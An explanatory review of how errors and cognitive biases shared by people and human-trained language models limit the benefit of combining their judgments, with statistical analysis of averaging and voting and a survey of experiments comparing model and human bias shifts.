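# Correlated errors between people and human-trained models as a limit on complementarity

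## The question and the ideas it rests on

People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for advice on medical, financial and everyday decisions. A second opinion helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. But language models learn from human writing and ratings, and may have picked up human errors from them. Researchers in psychology, computer science and management ask how much any shared errors limit what a person and a model can achieve together.

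An experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) shows the difficulty. The psychologists asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under the first programme "400 people will die", while the second carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option.

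Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same pair of programmes. Either choice is defensible, but a preference that reverses with the wording is much harder to defend. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980) had reported a wider swing a year earlier, with shares of 76% and 13% on a slightly different text.

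Suppose a health official reads the version worded in terms of deaths, leans towards the gamble, and pastes the same text into a language model for a second opinion. If the model's answers shift with the wording as people's do, it will favour the gamble too. The official will feel surer, although the same wording influenced both opinions. A model that made the same choice under both wordings would disagree with most people under one of them, and that disagreement might lead the official to recheck the numbers.

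### Three biases, and the vocabulary of error

The disease problem is the standard example of *framing*, in which describing the same options differently changes which one people choose. People tend to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and accept it when they look like losses, so describing outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved can reverse their preference.

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to shift an estimate toward a number they were given first. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group given 10 and 45 in the group given 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

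*Stereotyping* means judging a person by resemblance to a type and neglecting other evidence, such as how common the type is. In an experiment from the same 1974 article, subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. They gave essentially the same answers whether the group had 70 engineers or 30. By Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence), the odds should have been more than five times as high with 70 engineers. The type can also be a social group, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman.

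All three are *biases* in the statistical sense, errors that run in the same direction on average across cases. *Noise* is the scatter of errors around their average. In an interview published by Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman explained that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. If a judge's sentences are two months too long on average, with a standard deviation of four months, the mean squared error is 4 + 16 = 20, and most of it is noise. Kahneman also pointed out that "bias" can refer to the psychological mechanism behind an error. A model might have the same average error as people through a different mechanism, but the value of its advice depends on the average error.

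A *shared bias* is a bias that the person and the model both have, in the same direction. Averaging two estimates partly cancels errors in opposite directions, but not errors in the same direction. The 1974 article gives an example in which both sets of estimates came from people. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Those who saw the sequence in ascending order gave a median of 512, and those who saw it in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320, so both medians were far too low, and any average of them would be too.

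*Error correlation* is the degree to which the person's and the model's errors rise and fall together from case to case. Suppose a person's estimates on four cases are too high by 5, 1, 5 and 1, and a model's by 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both overshoot by 3 on average, which is a shared bias, but the error correlation is zero because the size of the person's error on a case doesn't help predict the size of the model's. Averaging the two sets of estimates would reduce the scatter but leave the overshoot of 3. Now suppose both err by 2, −2, 2 and −2. Neither is biased, but their errors are perfectly correlated, so the model's estimates cannot correct the person's. Evidence that a model and its users have the same biases is therefore not evidence that they fail on the same cases, or vice versa.

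### Complementarity and augmentation

A person and a model achieve *complementarity* when together they do better than either does alone. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) define this in terms of average loss, the average penalty for errors. The team's loss must be lower than both the person's and the model's. *Augmentation* requires only that the person does better with the model than without it, even if the model alone would do better still.

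Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task of 25 cases. The model alone gets 13 wrong, the person alone gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. A team that made 14 mistakes would achieve augmentation but not complementarity, because it would do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. A team that always chose the right answer when either the person or the model had it would make only 5 mistakes.

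That last figure depends entirely on the overlap. If the two error counts stay the same but the person fails on every case the model gets wrong, even the best possible choice between their answers leaves 13 mistakes, and the person adds nothing to the model's score. With the least overlap the counts allow, 3 mistakes would remain. If the errors were independent, we would expect about 8 joint failures, so the example's 5 assumes negatively correlated errors, which is a favourable case. A joint failure can also sometimes be corrected through discussion. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and a model that outputs "no cancer". Both are wrong, but in different ways, and an exchange of reasons leads to the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour.

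In practice augmentation is common and complementarity is rare. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled earlier experiments and found augmentation on average but not complementarity, which they call "human-AI synergy". In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. On the 171 effect sizes where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 standard deviations. The exact figures deserve some caution, because results vary a great deal between experiments and AI agents did most of the screening and data extraction with only small human audits. The results also don't show why combinations fall short. The person and the AI could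 be making the same errors, or the person could be unable to tell which answer is right when the two differ.

Complementarity is also a narrow measure. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that two very poor judges can achieve it just by doing less badly together than either does alone, and that nobody can compute it until the correct answers are known. An official facing the disease problem doesn't have those answers, so can't compute it.

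### How human data gets into a model

Developers make a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) from the ones before it. Any regularity in the text can help with that prediction, including habitual ways of reacting to a gain or describing a librarian. The developers then tune the model on example answers written by people, and adjust it towards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Many developers also train it on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and computer code, and on material from other models, where the human influence is less direct. A *human-trained model* is one that learned from human writing, labels or ratings. The term covers all the well-known chatbots, as well as simpler systems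 such as a classifier that learned from doctors' diagnoses.

### The argument under test

The worry about advice from such models comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advice offsets a person's error only where the adviser errs differently.
2. Models trained on human data make the errors that people make.
3. So their advice cannot offset those errors.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute in its extreme form. If a person and a model always gave identical answers, there would be no point in combining them, as Hemmer and colleagues remark. For the graded form, Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article cites the elementary statistical result that several sources of a given quality predict better when they are independent than when they overlap. They add that people feel more confident when sources overlap, because overlapping sources tend to agree. Treating two sources as independent although they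 rest on the same evidence or share the same errors is called *correlation neglect*. The official who took the model's agreement as confirmation made this mistake.

How different the errors must be depends on what the person knows about the model. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a decision-maker who wants a rule for using a model's predictions that is sure to beat ignoring them. If she knows exactly how good the predictions are, such a rule exists whenever they contain useful information beyond her own, even if her errors and the model's are positively correlated. If she knows only that the predictions are better than nothing by some minimum amount, a safe rule exists when the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. When they are positively correlated, it exists only if the model is good enough, and her own judgement noisy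 enough, to outweigh the correlation. The basic analysis assumes that errors average out to zero, so it doesn't cover shared bias. Even so, it counts against reading premise 1 as all or nothing.

A model's errors can also differ from people's by being smaller. In the wheel of fortune example, the anchor moved people's median estimates from 25 to 45, a gap of 20 points. If a model had the same bias in a weaker form, its estimates might move only from 32 to 38. People who averaged their own estimates with the model's would get 28.5 and 41.5, a gap of 13, so the model would help them even though it errs in the same direction. But the model's own gap is only 6, so as far as this bias goes, the result is augmentation without complementarity, and people would do better to adopt the model's estimates outright.

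Premise 2 covers a long list of errors and need not hold for all of them. A model could reverse its choice in the disease problem but still multiply one to eight correctly in either order, since the students made their mistake because they had only five seconds and stopped after the first few steps. Human writing also includes textbooks that describe these biases and warn against them, so training on it can teach a model the correction as well as the error. Tuning might even give a model the opposite bias. It is therefore more useful to ask for a *bias profile*, a list of the biases that a person, group or model shows with the direction and size of each, than to ask whether models are "biased like humans". The argument has force for biases that match in direction and size between people and models, and less or none for the others.

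The conclusion is also limited to the errors that a person and a model share. A model affected by framing exactly as people are could still reduce the noise in their judgments or supply a fact they lacked.

Premise 1 is largely a matter of mathematics, which can show how much a given overlap in errors reduces the benefit of combining answers in a given way. For premise 2, researchers need to give people and models the same problems and compare the direction and size of their biases. To show that human data causes the similarity, they must compare models before and after particular stages of training. They also need records of how people and models answered the same individual cases, because similar overall biases don't establish how strongly their errors correlate. The disease problem is poorly suited to measuring that correlation because a single answer to it is neither right nor wrong,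 and the bias appears only when answers to different wordings are compared.

Testing the conclusion requires experiments in which people receive the model's advice. Experimenters can establish augmentation by measuring the person alone and the person with the model, but to assess complementarity they must also measure the model alone. The word "cannot" in the conclusion may also be too strong, even if premise 2 is true of the models people use today, if a different prompt or different training can make a model's errors diverge from the user's.

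## What theory says about combining judgments that share errors

The simplest way to use a second opinion is to average it with one's own. Suppose a human and a model each estimate some quantity, such as the cost of a repair, over many cases. The human's error on each case is a constant bias, b_H, plus a random part with mean zero and standard deviation σ_H. The model's error has the same form, with bias b_M and standard deviation σ_M. The two random parts have correlation ρ.

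### The error of an average

The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its bias is (b_H + b_M)/2. For the noise, the variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, which here is ρσ_Hσ_M. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four. Adding squared bias and noise gives the mean squared error of the average:

((b_H + b_M)/2)² + (σ_H² + σ_M² + 2ρσ_Hσ_M)/4

The table shows this for two judges, each a person or a model, whose errors both have a standard deviation of 20.

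| Biases | ρ | Squared bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone, +10 | – | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Average, +10 and +10 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Average, +10 and +10 | 0.6 | 100 | 320 | 420 |
| Average, +10 and −10 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Averaging reduces the error by 200 when the random parts are independent, by 80 when their correlation is 0.6, and not at all when it is 1. The shared bias adds 100 to the error at any correlation, and this part disappears only when the biases have opposite signs.

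A constant bias does not affect ρ, so studies of correlation and studies of bias measure different terms of the formula.

The same psychological bias can appear as a shared bias or as a correlation between errors, depending on the choice of cases. Suppose an anchor raises both judges' estimates by 10 in half of the cases and lowers them by 10 in the other half, and each estimate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20. Neither judge is biased on average, but their errors each have a variance of 500 and share a covariance of 100, so the correlation is 0.2. The mean squared error of their average is 300, the same as in the second row of the table. An experimenter who used only high anchors would report a shared bias and no correlation, while one who mixed high and low anchors would report a correlation and no bias. The judges are equally susceptible to anchors in both experiments,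 and this adds 100 to the mean squared error of their average in each.

On a single case, averaging two estimates helps most when they fall on either side of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call *bracketing*. If the true cost is 100 and the estimates are 90 and 120, the judges are off by 10 and 20, while their average, 105, is off by only 5. If the estimates are 110 and 120, they don't bracket the truth, and their average is off by 15, which is the same as the judges' average error and worse than the better judge's 10. Measured by absolute error, averaging matches the average judge when the estimates don't bracket the truth and beats the average judge when they do. Squared error penalises large misses more heavily, so by that measure averaging beats the average judge whenever the two estimates differ. In the second example, the squared error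 of the average is 225, against a mean of 250 for the two judges.

The bracketing rate falls as shared bias or error correlation rises. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, two unbiased and independent judges bracket the truth half of the time. A shared bias of +10 lowers the rate to 43%, and adding an error correlation of 0.6 lowers it to 26%. Opposite biases of +10 and −10, with independent noise, give a rate of 57%. Larrick and Soll found that many of their subjects believed the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge.

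### Several advisers, and advisers of unequal quality

Someone who doubts one chatbot's answer might ask several others. If n judges all have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same error correlation ρ, the noise in their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent judges would have noise of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges to which the n correlated ones are equivalent:

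m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives this result, and *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) restates it in this form. At ρ = 0.6, two judges are worth 1.25 independent ones. (Dividing 400 by 1.25 gives the 320 in the table.) Ten judges are worth 1.56, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or 1.67. So if chatbots make similar errors, asking ten of them is worth little more than asking two.

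Most of the gain from a panel comes from the first few judges, even when the correlation between their errors is modest. At ρ = 0.3, six judges are worth 2.4 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 3.3. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports experiments consistent with this, with substantial improvement from as few as two to six judges. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) finds that dependent experts are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and argues for training experts in ways that keep their opinions relatively independent.

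The equivalent number describes only the noise. If the members of an unlimited panel all had a bias of +10, a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the panel's mean squared error would still be 340. The bias would contribute 100 and the shared noise 240.

So far the judges have been equally good and have had equal weight. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a general model for combining sources whose errors depend on each other. With two unbiased judges, the weight on the model's estimate that minimises the mean squared error is

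w = (σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_M)/(σ_H² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Hσ_M)

and the person's estimate gets the rest. Suppose the person's standard deviation is 10 and the model's is 20, so that the person alone has a mean squared error of 100. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the model is 20%, which lowers the error to 80. Equal weights would raise it to 125. At a correlation of 0.25 the best weight on the model is 12.5%, and the error is 94. At 0.5 the weight is zero, and the model can contribute nothing.

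In general, the weight on the noisier adviser, here the model, reaches zero at ρ = σ_H/σ_M. Below that point, if the model's estimate is higher than the person's, the person's is probably too low, so it makes sense to move it towards the model's. As the correlation rises, the gap between the two estimates predicts the person's error less well. At ρ = σ_H/σ_M the gap and the error are uncorrelated, so the gap no longer indicates which way to move.

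Above that point, the model's estimate becomes useful again, but with a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.8 in the same example, the best weight on the model is −33%, and the mean squared error falls back to 80, the same as with independent errors. The model's errors now resemble an exaggerated copy of the person's, so when its estimate is higher than hers, hers is probably too high as well, and she should lower it. Few people seem likely to use advice this way. They would need to know the correlation quite accurately, and a person who took a plain average at ρ = 0.8 would have a mean squared error of 205, about twice what she would have alone.

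The same formula applies when the model is the better judge. If the model's standard deviation is 10 and the person's is 20, the person's best weight falls to zero at a correlation of 0.5. She still gains from the advice because she can adopt the model's estimates, but this is augmentation without complementarity. If the model's standard deviation is a quarter of hers, her weight reaches zero at a correlation of 0.25. As models become more accurate, a lower correlation is enough to leave people with nothing to add to an average.

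### From averages to votes

Many decisions are choices between options, which people can't average, so they vote instead. The classic result on voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and jurors err independently, then a majority vote is right more often than any one juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three jurors is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

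Correlated votes weaken this result. If jurors who are each right 60% of the time always vote the same way, the majority is also right 60% of the time, however many jurors there are. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, analyse juries in which every pair of votes has the same correlation. They find that correlation makes a correct verdict less likely when the number of correct votes it requires is below a certain quota, and more likely when the number is above it. For example, three independent jurors with 60% accuracy are all correct only 22% of the time, but three who always vote alike are all correct 60% of the time. So a jury that needs unanimity can do better when its members share their errors, although it still does no better than one juror alone.

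For votes, unlike averages, the pairwise correlation doesn't determine how much accuracy a group loses. Suppose two juries each have 101 members who are right 60% of the time, and the pairwise correlation between votes is about 0.17 in both. In the first jury, everyone copies a single juror on a sixth of the cases and votes independently on the rest. The majority is right about 92% of the time. In the second jury, each juror has a 70% chance of being right on 80% of the cases, but only a 20% chance on the remaining 20%, where something in the case misleads most people. The majority is almost always right on the ordinary cases and almost never right on the misleading ones, so it is right about 80% of the time overall. Framing and anchoring are more like the second situation, because they arise from features of the case that push most people the same way. If those features also mislead models,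 adding models to the jury will not correct the verdicts.

One person and one model can't form a majority when they disagree. If a coin toss settles each disagreement, their combined accuracy is the average of their separate accuracies, however correlated their errors are. Doing better requires some indication of which one is more likely to be right in each case.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show that whether a combination beats both sides can depend on how each side's errors are spread across types of case. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average, doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades and an algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of case, and doctors using the algorithm give a weight of 75% to whichever judgment, theirs or the algorithm's, is more accurate on that type. If the doctors'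 errors are 1 and 0.5 on the two types, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the combination is off by 0.53. It beats the doctors but not the algorithm, which is augmentation but not complementarity. If the doctors' errors are instead 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's 0.2 and 0.8, each side's overall average is unchanged, but the combination is off by 0.45 and beats both.

Donahue and colleagues assume that the combined error on each type of case lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. Complementarity is therefore impossible in this framework if the algorithm does better on both types, for example with errors of 0.65 and 0.35 against the doctors' 1 and 0.5. The assumption also excludes the cancelling of opposite errors, which is how averaging improves accuracy, so all the gain has to come from relying on the more accurate party for each type of case. Donahue and colleagues prove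 that whenever their framework yields complementarity, at least one group does worse than it did with the person alone. In the successful example, patients of the second type had an error of 0.35 when doctors worked alone and have 0.46 with the algorithm.

### How close in ability the partners must be

Confidence can indicate whom to follow on a particular case. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model of people and image-recognition programs that label pictures and report how sure they are. In the model, each judge, human or program, has a hidden score for every possible label. The judge's ability, a, is how far the correct label's score exceeds the others on average, and all the scores include random noise. The noise in two judges' scores has a correlation ρ, much as in the formula for averages.

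Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter standard than complementarity as the term is used elsewhere. They ask when a person paired with a program does better than two people and also better than two programs. They prove that the accuracy of an optimally combined pair rises with a single number, r. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then for two people

r = a_H · √(2/(1 + ρ_HH))

with the same formula for two programs, and for a person and a program

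r = √((a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ_HM·a_H·a_M)/(1 − ρ_HM²))

A mixed pair, one person and one program, beats two people or two programs when its r is the highest of the three. The less the partners' scores correlate, the more they can differ in ability and still win. Steyvers and colleagues use example correlations of about 0.62 between two people, 0.71 between two programs and 0.33 between a person and a program. Putting these values into the formulas shows that the mixed pair wins if the program's ability is between 0.79 and 1.39 times the person's. If the correlation between person and program were zero, the range would widen to between 0.48 and 2.4 times. If it were 0.6, close to the correlation between two people, the range would shrink to between 0.99 and 1.08 times.

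As the correlation between person and program rises, the pair's accuracy falls until the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller ability to the larger, then rises again. This turning point corresponds to the point at which the weight on a noisier adviser reaches zero, and the gain beyond it again comes from using the weaker partner to cancel the stronger one's noise. Under the formulas, a mixed pair with a correlation of 0.6 can therefore also win when one partner is far weaker than the other, but only if the method of combining their judgments can use the weaker partner in this way.

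To test the theory, Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people label distorted photographs using 16 categories, and compared them with five image-recognition programs that the team had trained to varying degrees on the distortions. In 320 comparisons, a person paired with a program outperformed two people or two programs mainly in a narrow range where the person and program were similarly accurate. Within that range, a program less accurate than a person could still be a better partner for that person than another human. Adding confidence scores and a correction for typical mistakes raised the combined accuracy of a person and a program from 89.5% to 93.3% on the least distorted photographs, and from 63.6% to 74.8% on the most distorted.

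These correlations come from recognising objects in photographs, where people and programs often err in quite different ways. Language models and people may well share more errors on questions of judgement. If so, they would have to be closer in ability for their combined judgement to be better than either's alone.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that no rule based on answers and confidence can achieve complementarity once the correlation between errors passes a threshold, which they put at 0.8 for two judges with 80% accuracy. The published argument does not support this. Their formula gives a threshold of 3.2 at that accuracy, which would rule out nothing because correlations cannot exceed 1. They note that the formula is exact only for judges who do little better than chance, but the general claim that a threshold exists also fails. If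 two equally able judges receive evidence with normally distributed noise, averaging the evidence reduces the noise at any correlation below 1, although the gain shrinks as the correlation rises.

### Combining forecasts without knowing how they are related

All of these optimal combinations require knowing how the two judges' errors are related, which a person who opens a chatbot for a new task rarely knows. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) ask what can be guaranteed without that knowledge, even when both judges are *calibrated*, meaning that among all the cases to which a judge gives a 70% probability, the event happens 70% of the time. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by answering yes if their average is above one half, or by following whichever judge is more confident.

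Peng and colleagues prove that every such rule will in some situations be right less often than the *less* accurate of the two judges, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. A small example based on the construction in their proof shows how averaging can fail this way.

Suppose 12 patients come to a clinic, 9 ill and 3 healthy. The doctor recognises 7 of the ill patients with certainty. She can't distinguish the other 2 from the 3 healthy ones, so she gives all 5 a 40% probability of illness, which is calibrated. The model recognises with certainty the 2 ill patients she is unsure about, but can't distinguish the other 7 from the 3 healthy ones, so it gives those 10 a 70% probability. If each has to answer yes or no, the doctor calls her 5 uncertain patients healthy and is right about 10 of the 12, while the model calls everyone ill and is right about 9. Averaging their probabilities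 gives the 3 healthy patients a 55% chance of illness, so it also labels everyone ill and is right about 9.

If the doctor and the model swap roles for another 12 patients, each is right on 19 of the 24 patients, and their average is right on 18. Combining two calibrated and equally accurate judges has made the decisions worse here.

In this clinic, the patient is healthy whenever neither the doctor nor the model is certain. Someone who had compared both judges' past forecasts with the outcomes could discover this and get all 24 patients right. Calibration describes only how reliable each judge's probabilities are on their own, so it doesn't show what a forecast of 40% from one judge means when the other's is 70%.

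Whether averaging does harm here also depends on how performance is measured. A clinic that wants accurate probabilities rather than yes-or-no decisions can use the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. Over the 24 patients, this error is 0.138 for the doctor, 0.138 for the model and 0.104 for their average. Peng and colleagues, whose theorem concerns only the accuracy of yes-or-no answers, note that the average can never have a higher squared error than the worse judge.

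The result also concerns the worst case. It shows that any given rule fails in some situation, but not how common such situations are. Peng and colleagues find that combining works reliably if the judges are independent, as in Condorcet's theorem, or if someone has learned from data how their forecasts jointly relate to outcomes. They recommend learning from data because nobody can ensure that a person and a model are independent. They also describe a rule that is safe without such data, which is to always follow one judge except when the other is completely certain. This works because a calibrated judge who is certain is always right. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because that forecast may be much less reliable when the other judge disagrees.

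### How much knowledge is enough

Byun and Wilder analyse the case where a person has partial knowledge of how the errors are related. They point out that a scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of possible experiments and compare the predictions with her own, but running the experiments to see who was right is expensive. So they assume she knows how her forecasts and the model's vary together, but not how closely the model's follow the truth.

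Byun and Wilder write θ for the true value, φ_H for the person's forecast and φ_AI for the model's. Var(φ_H) is the variance of her forecasts over all cases, and Var(φ_H|θ), the noise in her forecasts, is the variance that remains once the true value is fixed. δ is the smallest covariance she considers possible between the model's forecasts and the true value, and γ is the largest she considers possible between her errors and the model's. Byun and Wilder scale her forecasts to be right on average at every level, so when she forecasts 3, the true value averages 3.

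Under normally distributed errors, they prove that some positive weight on the model's forecast is sure to lower her mean squared error if, and only if,

γ < δ · Var(φ_H|θ)/Var(φ_H)

Suppose the truth has a variance of 1, her forecasts have a variance of 0.5, and δ is 0.4. With the paper's scaling, the ratio on the right equals 1 − Var(φ_H)/Var(θ), which is 0.5, so γ must be below 0.2. If she is a better forecaster and her forecasts have a variance of 0.8, they capture 80% of the variation in the truth. The ratio then falls to 0.2, and γ must be below 0.08. A better forecaster can therefore tolerate less error covariance before taking the model's advice becomes a risk. When the condition holds, the gain she can count on grows with the square of the margin, so it is tiny near the limit.

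The covariance between the two forecasts is the covariance of their errors plus a part that arises because both follow the truth. With this, the algebra in their proof reduces the condition to a simpler one, that the covariance between the model's forecasts and hers must be smaller than δ. In both numerical examples, it must be below 0.4. She can therefore safely give the model some weight if she is sure that its forecasts follow the truth more closely than they follow her own. If they follow hers at least as closely, its forecasts may largely repeat what she already thinks, including her mistakes. This is a serious possibility for a model that learned from what people like her have written.

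Byun and Wilder also prove that positive error correlation need not rule out a gain if she does know how closely the model follows the truth. Suppose her forecasts again have a variance of 0.5 and a mean squared error of 0.5 on their own. The model's forecasts have a variance of 0.8 and a covariance of 0.4 with hers. If she knows that their covariance with the truth is 0.6, the best combination (0.67 times her forecast plus 0.42 times the model's) lowers her mean squared error to 0.42, even though the errors are positively correlated. If she knows only that the covariance with the truth is between 0.3 and 0.6, the same combination could raise her error to as much as 0.67. Any weight she gives the model could then make her forecasts worse, because the model's covariance with the truth might be lower than its covariance with her forecasts.

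The requirement on error covariance also applies to yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund an experiment. Byun and Wilder construct a rule that overrides a decision-maker's choice only when the model's forecast justifies doing so even under the most pessimistic assumptions she considers possible. This is consistent with the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which concerns rules that must work for every possible relationship between the two judges. Byun and Wilder's decision-maker has already ruled out some of those relationships, so her rule only has to work for the rest.

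In their simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, the safe rule for numerical forecasts beat the person alone only when her signal was noisier than the model's, and by a large margin only when her signal was very noisy. In the real forecasting data they examined, the errors of people and language models were also positively correlated.

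## Experiments that compare the biases of people and models

To test whether people and models share a bias, researchers write two versions of a problem that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer, such as the wording or an arbitrary number. Each person usually sees one version, and the model answers each version in a separate conversation, so neither can compare the two. The researchers then calculate the *shift*, which is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, and compare the model's shift with people's.

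Binz and Schulz took this approach with GPT-3 in 2023. Valencia-Clavijo's *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports that they found human-like patterns on several tasks, along with weaknesses in reasoning.

A model's answer to a question usually varies between conversations because the model picks its words partly at random, so experimenters often ask the same question many times. A hundred runs measure the model's shift on that question precisely, but they are more like a hundred answers from one person than one answer from each of a hundred people. They don't show whether the model would shift on other questions, so the number of different problems in an experiment matters more than the number of responses.

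### Four possible results

In the wheel of fortune experiment, people's median estimates differed by 20 points depending on the anchor they were given. The table shows what that gap would be if people averaged their estimates with a model's.

| The model's shift | Model's gap | Gap after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, similar size | 20 | 20 |
| Same direction, larger | 30 | 25 |
| Absent | 0 | 10 |
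| Opposite | −20 | 0 |

If a model has the same bias as people, averaging their estimates with the model's leaves the bias unchanged. If the model's bias is larger, its advice makes people's bias worse. Averaging with a model that lacks the bias halves it, and adopting that model's estimates outright would remove it.

If a model's bias is equal in size and opposite in direction to people's, averaging their estimates cancels the bias. People who simply adopted the model's estimates would exchange one bias for another. If the model's opposite bias were more than three times as large as people's, even the average would be more biased than people's own estimates.

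Many models shift in the same direction as people but by less. Their advice reduces the bias without removing it.

### A large test without a human baseline

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios with blanks for items such as a job or a number, and filled each one in 25 ways. They presented every version at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts. Some models answered the whole set at several settings of randomness, bringing the total to about 2.8 million responses. A program identified the option each response favoured and classified the response as biased, unbiased or unrelated.

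Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small Alibaba model. No people answered the same scenarios, so the range doesn't show whether models are more or less biased than people, or whether they have the same biases.

A high bias score does not necessarily indicate a human-like bias. In one example, a room full of people starts laughing as you enter, and the model can call this good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased because nothing in the scenario supports them, so a model that picked at random would score 67% on this question. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 79% on this type of bias. Some of the errors made by the highest-scoring models may come from misunderstanding the question.

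The scoring also treats some defensible choices as errors. In another example, the model can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble that yields 150 on average but might lose 50. Taking the sure 100 counts as biased, though a cautious person could reasonably prefer it. The classic experiments avoid this problem by comparing answers to two versions of the same question.

The results are more useful for comparing one model or bias with another. The models seldom showed confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that supports what one already believes. About half of their answers were biased in tests of representativeness, the form of stereotyping in which people judge by resemblance to a type.

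### Six models and 2,058 people

Zhang and Ma (2026) directly compared people and models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They used existing data on 2,058 Americans who had answered a long series of questions about themselves and completed 16 classic tests of bias and a pricing task. To create a *digital twin* of each person, they gave a model a written profile based on that person's answers and asked it to complete the tasks as that person would. Six models each simulated every participant, answering each question once.

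The table below gives the shifts on four of the tests, calculated from the averages that Zhang and Ma report. The first is a version of the disease problem, answered on a scale where higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the gamble. The second is a question about how many countries there are in Africa, posed after a low or a high anchor.

The third test is the *Linda problem*, which describes a woman who resembles the stereotype of a feminist. People asked how likely she is to be a feminist bank teller give higher ratings than people asked how likely she is to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The last test, on *sunk costs*, measures whether people stick with something because they have already paid for it. A positive number means a shift in the usual human direction.

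| | Disease problem | African countries | Linda problem | Sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 21.9 | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 0.29 | 7.5 | 0.49 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.14 | 6.6 | 0.74 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.51 | 14.6 | 2.26 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 2.67 | 0.0 | 2.70 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.43 | 0.0 | 2.26 | −11.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.40 | 1.6 | 1.23 | −1.8 |

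All four possible results appear here, three of them in Qwen 2.5 Max alone. It shifts almost three times as much as people do on the disease problem and the Linda problem, does not shift for anchoring, and shifts in the opposite direction for sunk costs. Consulting it would help someone with one of these biases and harm them with another.

Zhang and Ma conclude that the twins were generally more rational than people. This holds for most of the models, but DeepSeek V4-Flash is an exception, which shows that newer models are not necessarily less biased. By Zhang and Ma's count, it reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects, while the two older DeepSeek models reproduced 7 each. It also shifted more than the older models on framing, anchoring and the Linda problem.

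### Framing

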